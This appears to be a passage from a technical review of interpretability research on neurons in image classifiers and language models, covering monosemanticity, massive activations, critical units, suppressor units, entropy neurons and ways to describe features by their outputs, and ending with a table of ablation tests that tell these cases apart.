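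*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) had earlier found a similar trade-off in much smaller models. Adding neurons made the models more monosemantic but increased the compute needed to run them, and simple attempts to reduce that compute through sparsity made performance much worse. But when each input contained only a few features, changing the models' starting values alone made them more monosemantic, with no loss of performance.

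### The dispute over monosemanticity and performance

Some researchers believe that monosemantic neurons hold large models back. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, proposed that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer such neurons, and tried to reproduce the benefit in smaller ones. They look for activations far from a neuron's average, using the score

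(activation − average)² / variance

Wang and colleagues then replace the highest-scoring activations with the average. On its own, this replacement causes training to raise the activations it is meant to lower. If a neuron outputs 7 for cats and 1 on average, later layers receive 1, and training pushes the original 7 up towards 8 to compensate. They therefore reverse the training signal for that neuron, so the 7 falls towards 6.

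The gains were small. On GLUE, a set of language tests, the average score of the language model BERT rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or to 80.5 after tuning. For three image classifiers, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 0 to 0.2 points before tuning. It is doubtful that lower monosemanticity caused these gains. The simple replacement raised monosemanticity by Wang and colleagues' measure, yet one version of it improved the GLUE score to 79.8 and did about as well on ImageNet. Interfering with a few strong activations during training may help for some other reason, as dropout does.

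Their score also reflects how rarely a neuron activates more than what it responds to. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 for one input in a hundred and 0 for the rest. Each input that activates it scores 99, whether those inputs all show cats or half show cats and half show buses.

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, dispute the link between monosemanticity and model size. Using a different measure, based on each neuron's input weights and bias, they found no consistent relationship. For instance, the two largest GPT-2 models were more monosemantic than a smaller one. They also found that training a model on people's preferences between answers increased monosemanticity in its early layers, and concluded that developers should encourage monosemanticity. They added a term to this training to make the model's activity differ more between inputs, and reported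 better results.

This doesn't settle the matter either, because Yan and colleagues' added term can't distinguish single neurons from other directions. It depends only on the angles between patterns of activity, which don't change when a layer is rotated. But Bau and colleagues found that rotation can leave far fewer concepts with a matching unit. A model could therefore score well on the term even if all its neurons were thoroughly mixed.

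In a follow-up, *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) applied their score to 1,000 random neurons in each of six Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that the score fell as model size increased. Larger models could still have more monosemantic neurons in total. Rosetta neurons, for example, become more numerous and more selective in larger models but make up a smaller share of all neurons, so a random sample would mostly miss them.

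Results on robustness are also mixed. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) found that monosemantic features are more robust to noisy inputs, wrong training labels and unfamiliar kinds of data, whereas Leavitt and Morcos found that lower class selectivity improves robustness to noise. The two studies measured different properties, so both may be right. The July 2026 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* still treats the effect of monosemanticity on a model's abilities as an open question. A fair test would compare models with the same training data and computing budget, and check directly whether their neurons had become more monosemantic.

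## Recognising units that matter but say little about their input

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* found that most neurons in large language models are relatively unselective, but a unit with a low selectivity score can still matter. It may supply a constant that later layers depend on, cancel noise in another unit, or change the output in a way that no label for the input captures. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by altering the unit, because the effect is different in each.

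### A constant that the network depends on

A unit with the same activation for every photograph has a class selectivity index and mutual information of 0, but zeroing it can still cause errors. Suppose such a unit in the bus, boat, dog and flower classifier always outputs 10 and connects only to the bus score in the last layer, with a weight of 0.5. Zeroing the unit lowers that score by 5, so the network misclassifies every bus photograph where the bus score had led by less than 5. Fixing the unit at its average, which is also 10, changes nothing.

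Zeroing this unit harms recognition of buses and no other class, much as removing the bed unit mainly harmed recognition of youth hostels and bedrooms. A drop in recognition of only one class is therefore weak evidence that a unit detects that class, unless fixing the unit at its average value also causes the drop.

Large language models contain something close to this. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, and every layer adds to it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few of these numbers are far larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600, while the median magnitude is 0.2. They call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around a thousand times the median. LLaMA2-7B has at most four of these in a text. They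 occur only at positions 1415 and 2533 in the list, and only for the first token and the first full stop or line break.

Their size hardly depends on the text. Across 100 passages, the largest had an average of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, or about 5.5 per cent of the average. For an activation of median size, the standard deviation was larger than the average. Sun and colleagues then altered the massive activations in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual:

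| Massive activations in LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Fixed at zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Fixed at their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. The model evidently needs the massive activations, but not the small differences in them between texts.

These units are constant across texts but vary between tokens within a text. Unit 1415 is huge at one or two tokens and small at the others, so a score computed over tokens would rate it as extremely selective for the first token. An average used to fix the unit's value must also come only from the tokens where the unit is huge. In a passage of 4,096 tokens with two activations of 2,500 and the rest near zero, the average over all tokens is about 1.2, and fixing the unit at that value would be almost the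 same as zeroing it. Sun and colleagues avoided this by averaging only the massive activations.

The attention layers seem to use the constants. For each token, an attention head takes a weighted average of information from that token and earlier ones. Once the massive activations appear, most of the weight goes to the tokens that carry them. Normalisation, a rescaling step before attention, leaves little of those tokens except the massive entries, so they contribute nearly the same vector whatever the text, and the head in effect adds a constant.

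Sun and colleagues tested this explanation by training three GPT-2 models. In one, every attention head could also put weight on an extra learned vector that did not depend on the text. This model performed as well as the ordinary one and developed no massive activations, which is good evidence that ordinary models develop them because they lack such a vector, at least at the size of GPT-2.

Some image transformers have massive activations too. One family has extra learned tokens called registers, which its developers thought collected information about the whole picture. Fixing every register at its average in every layer left the largest model's ImageNet accuracy at 87.0 per cent and changed the smaller models' accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The registers may respond to the picture, but the models classify about as accurately without that response.

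### Small sets of critical units

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of units whose removal makes a language model collapse. They added strong random noise to the input 100 times and ranked the units by how much their activations changed on average. Then they zeroed one more unit at a time, starting from the top of the ranking, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

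In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, zeroing 3 to 45 units was enough to severely impair performance. Zeroing three units in Qwen2.5-72B raised its perplexity from about 10 to over 22,000 and reduced its scores on all seven benchmarks to zero. The same units ranked highest for texts in five languages, as long as the text had more than ten tokens.

Llama-3.2-1B has a critical set of four units that removing units one at a time would have missed. The model's normal perplexity is 17.9. Zeroing any one of the four raised it to at most 18.5, and zeroing any three raised it to at most 24.9, but zeroing all four raised it to 1.6 million.

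Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, found a similar set in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that can describe pictures. Removing four units left it producing gibberish or nothing, and the four were the same for pictures of ten kinds of object, including dogs, trains and cups. Removing four random units had a negligible effect. A second model, InstructBLIP, collapsed only after the removal of 1,000 to 14,400 units, depending on the object.

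The same units matter for every language and every kind of object, so their importance probably doesn't come from detecting a particular language or kind of object. They could still respond selectively, since these results only measure importance.

Some critical units may simply create the massive activations. LLaVA's language model is a descendant of LLaMA2-7B, in which massive activations appear in layer 2, at two places in the hidden state, and stay almost constant until layer 30. LLaVA's four critical units are outputs of the second and thirty-first layers, two in each, so they could be the units that add the massive values and later cancel them. Lu and colleagues found these units by ranking on activation size alone. Qin and colleagues' ranking also favours large activations because it uses absolute changes, so a unit that falls from 2,000 to 1,900 outranks one that falls from 10 to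 0.

There is some evidence against this explanation. Qin and colleagues ranked units by size in three models of about 70 billion parameters, and removing even the top 1,000 raised perplexity only modestly. They also argue that critical units are not just outliers in scale, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. That rules out rounding errors, but removing a unit that supplies a large constant would also cause the same collapse at each precision. A more informative test would fix each critical unit at its average for the token position. Normal perplexity would mean that the units supply constants, while a rise would mean that they carry something that varies with the text.

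### A unit that cancels another unit's noise

A unit can also vary a great deal, carry no information about the class, and still be essential for interpreting another unit. Suppose one unit responds to yellow, and its activation depends both on whether the photograph shows a bus and on how warm the light was. A second unit responds only to the light. In a simplified version,

x₁ = signal + noise

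x₂ = noise

The signal is 1 for a bus and −1 for anything else, the two are equally common, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. An observer who sees only x₁ and guesses "bus" whenever it is positive is right 69 per cent of the time, while one who sees only x₂ is right half the time, because x₂ is independent of the signal. But x₁ − x₂ equals the signal, so an observer who sees both is always right.

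In bits, x₁ alone carries about 0.16, x₂ alone carries none, and the pair carries 1. To someone who already has x₁, then, x₂ is worth 0.84 bits, about five times what x₁ is worth alone. Anyone who ranked units by selectivity and trained a classifier on the best ones would drop x₂ and could never do better than 69 per cent. (Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a suppressor.)

Imperfect cancellation still helps. If x₂ also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best combination is x₁ − 0.8x₂, which is right 87 per cent of the time.

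The second unit is selective for lighting, and it would get a high score if the photographs had lighting labels. It looks useless only because the score measures selectivity for buses.

Neuroscientists run a similar risk when they leave out cells with no visible response. *Spike-timing-dependent ensemble encoding by non-classically responsive cortical neurons* examined such cells in the auditory and frontal cortex of rats performing a task. Their average firing rates did not noticeably follow the stimulus or the task. But an algorithm that used the timing of their spikes in single trials found significant information about both the stimulus and the rat's decision.

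Unlike x₂, these cells can carry information of their own that averaging removes. A cell might fire five evenly spaced spikes after one sound and five in a quick burst after another. Its average rate would be the same for both sounds, just as a feature map can have the same average for buses and boats but be active in different places. Measuring the activity in more detail can reveal this information, whereas x₂ has to be examined together with its partner.

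*Hierarchical Summary Statistics Encoding Across Primary Visual and Posterior Parietal Cortices* is closer to the second situation. It reports that cells with little tuning to the overall direction of motion still contributed to a precise population code for it. Leaving out half of the nominally untuned cells barely worsened decoding. The paper cites this as evidence that untuned cells are informative in combination, but it would also be expected if they contributed very little. Leaving out all of them and retraining the decoder would separate the two possibilities.

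### Units that change a model's confidence

Some units are easier to describe by what they do to the output than by what activates them. The best-understood examples are entropy neurons, in the last layer of language models. When a model's probabilities for the next token have high entropy, its confidence is low. Gurnee and colleagues gave these neurons their name in 2024, after finding that raising their activation changed the entropy more than raising that of other neurons did. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out the mechanism:

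1. The neuron adds a multiple of its output weights, which are unusually large, to the hidden state.
2. A final normalisation divides the hidden state by its standard deviation. The neuron has made this larger, so everything else in the hidden state shrinks.
3. The unembedding matrix turns the result into a score for each token. It maps the part that the neuron added to almost zero, so the neuron favours no particular token.
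4. All the scores are now smaller in proportion, so the probabilities are more even, but the order of the tokens is the same.

A hidden state with three entries shows this. Suppose normalisation divides the hidden state by its length, and the scores for "cat" and "dog" are then ten times the first and second entries respectively. The third entry affects the scores only through the length. If the hidden state is (4, 3, 0), its length is 5 and the scores are 8 and 6, which gives "cat" a probability of 88 per cent. An entropy neuron that adds 12 to the third entry raises the length to 13. The scores fall to about 3.1 and 2.3, and the probability of "cat" falls to 68 per cent, though "cat" is still more likely than "dog".

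In GPT-2 Small, the hidden state has 768 entries, and about a dozen directions in it have almost no effect on the token scores. The entropy neurons' output weights lie almost entirely in those directions. It is surprising that training leaves any such directions, since the model must produce 50,257 token scores from only 768 numbers.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron at its average and measured how much the loss changed, up or down. They then did the same while holding the divisor in the final normalisation at its original value, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect:

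share of the effect through normalisation = 1 − direct effect / total effect

In the example with "cat" and "dog", holding the length at 5 would leave both scores unchanged, so the share is 1. The direct and total effects did not differ significantly for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. For some of these six, the direct effect was a small fraction of the total. The researchers found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and LLaMA2 models with up to 7 billion parameters.

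Fixing the entropy neurons of LLaMA2-7B at their average activations changed the model's confidence but rarely changed its top prediction. An ablation study that only counted changed answers would have made these neurons look unimportant.

The neurons are useful because they limit the loss from confident mistakes. One of the strongest in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It also responds to repeated text. When a sequence of 100 tokens appears twice in a row, the model becomes very confident the second time, and the neuron's activation changes. Capping the activation at its average from the first time lowered the entropy by up to 70 per cent. A selectivity score for topics or languages could easily miss this response, but one that compared repeated text with new text might detect it.

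Stolfo and colleagues also discovered token frequency neurons, which move the model's predictions towards or away from the overall frequency of each token. One such neuron in Pythia-410M moves predictions towards these frequencies by suppressing common tokens, apparently because the model tends to predict them even more often than they occur. The tokens it promotes would, on their own, suggest that it moves predictions away from these frequencies.

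### Describing units by the tokens they promote

For many other units, the promoted tokens are a good guide to what the unit does. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of finding these tokens for neurons and sparse autoencoder features. VocabProj multiplies the feature's vector by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. TokenChange amplifies the feature while the model processes 32 short random texts, then lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then turns the list into a description.

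A description of the inputs that activate a feature can leave out how the feature affects the model's output. For example, one feature activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, but it promotes words to do with war. Together, these facts suggest that it helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each feature's description against both its inputs and its outputs. In the input test, a language model wrote sentences that fitted the description and sentences that didn't, and the description passed if the fitting sentences activated the feature more on average. In the output test, the model containing the feature generated three sets of texts, one with that feature amplified and one for each of two random features. A judge had to pick the set that matched the description, and guessing would be right a third of the time.

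Descriptions based on activating inputs generally did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall.

In a sample of 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests, the two descriptions were similar for 41 and had no clear relation for 13. For 23, they described different aspects that fitted together, and for the remaining 23, the output description was a broader version of the input description.

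Output descriptions can also help with "dead" features, which never activate on a dataset, so their selectivity can't be measured. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built new inputs for such features from the tokens those features promote or suppress. These inputs activated 62 per cent of the dead features in autoencoders trained on the hidden state, but only 9 per cent of those in autoencoders trained on the output of feed-forward layers, which contain the neurons. Many features had therefore looked dead only because the dataset lacked a suitable input. In most of the successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough to activate the feature.

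A list of tokens can describe only what tokens express. An entropy neuron's effect barely appears in such a list, because the unembedding matrix maps the neuron's output weights to nearly zero.

#### Separate scores for input and output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each autoencoder feature one score for each side. Both scores start from the twenty tokens that the feature's vector promotes most. The input score looks at the tokens that activate the feature most strongly and takes the share of them that are on this list. For the output score, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued the phrase "In my experience," and calculated, for the token on the list that the model ranked highest,

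(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is how much this rises when the feature is amplified.

In an early layer of Gemma-2, a feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in a late layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderate amplification produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Features rarely scored high on both. Input scores were high in early layers, output scores were high in late layers, and both were low in the middle layers.

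An input score of 0 means that a feature activates on different tokens from those it promotes. Such a feature can still be selective. For example, a feature that activated only on "blonde" and promoted "hair" would have an input score of 0 but perfect precision for "blonde". We would expect this mismatch in late layers because language models predict the next token.

The output score is useful for steering, which means amplifying a feature to push a model's text towards a concept. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering, removing features with an output score below 0.1 raised the result from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer (a factor of 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another (a factor of 1.2). Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but this seems to be relative to the benchmark's earlier published results, which were lower than their own unfiltered results. *Enhancing SAE-based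 Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that ranking features by activation statistics alone is not the best way to choose them for steering.

A score can also be computed without a list of tokens. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all tokens when a feature's activation is set to a chosen value. In the example with "cat" and "dog", one probability falls by 0.20 and the other rises by 0.20, so the entropy neuron would score 0.40. This score can detect any kind of effect, but it doesn't show what the effect is.

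#### Reading a neuron from its weights

One can also look for a neuron's role in its weights, without running the model. The study of Rosetta neurons did this by measuring the kurtosis of each neuron's effects on the tokens. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, tested a similar measure on neurons that earlier work had linked to a single concept. The median neuron in this group had a higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of random neurons from the same layers in one model, and 95 per cent in another.

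Most neurons favour several unrelated groups of tokens, so Avrahamy and colleagues split each neuron's weights into simpler directions. Their method, ROTATE, rotates the weight vector to minimise

loss = −λ log(1 + kurtosis) + 1 − cosine similarity to the original weights

The first term favours directions that strongly affect only a few tokens, the second keeps the direction close to the real neuron, and λ sets the balance between them. The method then hides the tokens that contributed most and repeats the search, fifty times for each weight vector.

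To check the directions, the researchers prompted a model to put vectors into words. Removing one direction from a neuron's output weights made the tokens for that direction 87 to 90 per cent less frequent in the model's answers. Removing a different direction made those same tokens 14 to 24 per cent more frequent on average. Each direction seems to account for a different part of what the neuron promotes.

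The method also produced good descriptions of inputs when applied to the weights that control when a neuron activates. In Llama-3.1-8B, a judge compared these descriptions with ones based on the strongest activations, and preferred them in 63 to 69 per cent of comparisons on moderately activating text. On the strongest activations, they roughly tied with descriptions from a method that combined activating texts and promoted tokens. Splitting the weights needs no data, but writing the descriptions does, because the language model that wrote them also received texts that matched each direction.

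Kurtosis can also mislead, because it depends on how a neuron's effects are distributed across the tokens, not on how large they are. A neuron with a negligible direct effect can therefore have the same kurtosis as one with a large effect.

### Tests that tell the cases apart

The table can help determine whether a unit with a low selectivity score matters, and how, by showing what to expect from the three kinds of unit. The average should come from the same token position, and the last test applies only to networks with a final normalisation.

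| Test | Constant unit | Noise-cancelling unit | Entropy neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the unit at zero | Possibly severe damage | More wrong answers | Confidence changes, answers mostly don't |
| Fix it at its average | No change | More wrong answers | Confidence changes, answers mostly don't |
| Leave it out and retrain a classifier for the class | No change | Accuracy falls | Little or no change |
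| Fix it at its average and freeze the divisor in the final normalisation | No change | Still more wrong answers | Most of the effect disappears |

Another useful test is to replace the unit's activation with its activation for a different, randomly chosen input. This changes nothing for a constant unit. For x₂, it reduces accuracy from 100 to 64 per cent, compared with 69 per cent when the unit is fixed at its average. Accuracy falls further because the original noise stays and the replacement adds more.

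If none of these tests has an effect, the unit may still matter in combination with others, as the four critical units of Llama-3.2-1B do. The next step is to remove it together with other units, such as those with the largest activations in the same layer.

Amplifying a feature is a poor substitute for these tests. To calculate their output score, Arad and colleagues increased a feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature at that token, a level that ordinary text may never produce. A high score shows that the feature can change the output, but measuring how much the model depends on the feature requires altering it at its normal activations.
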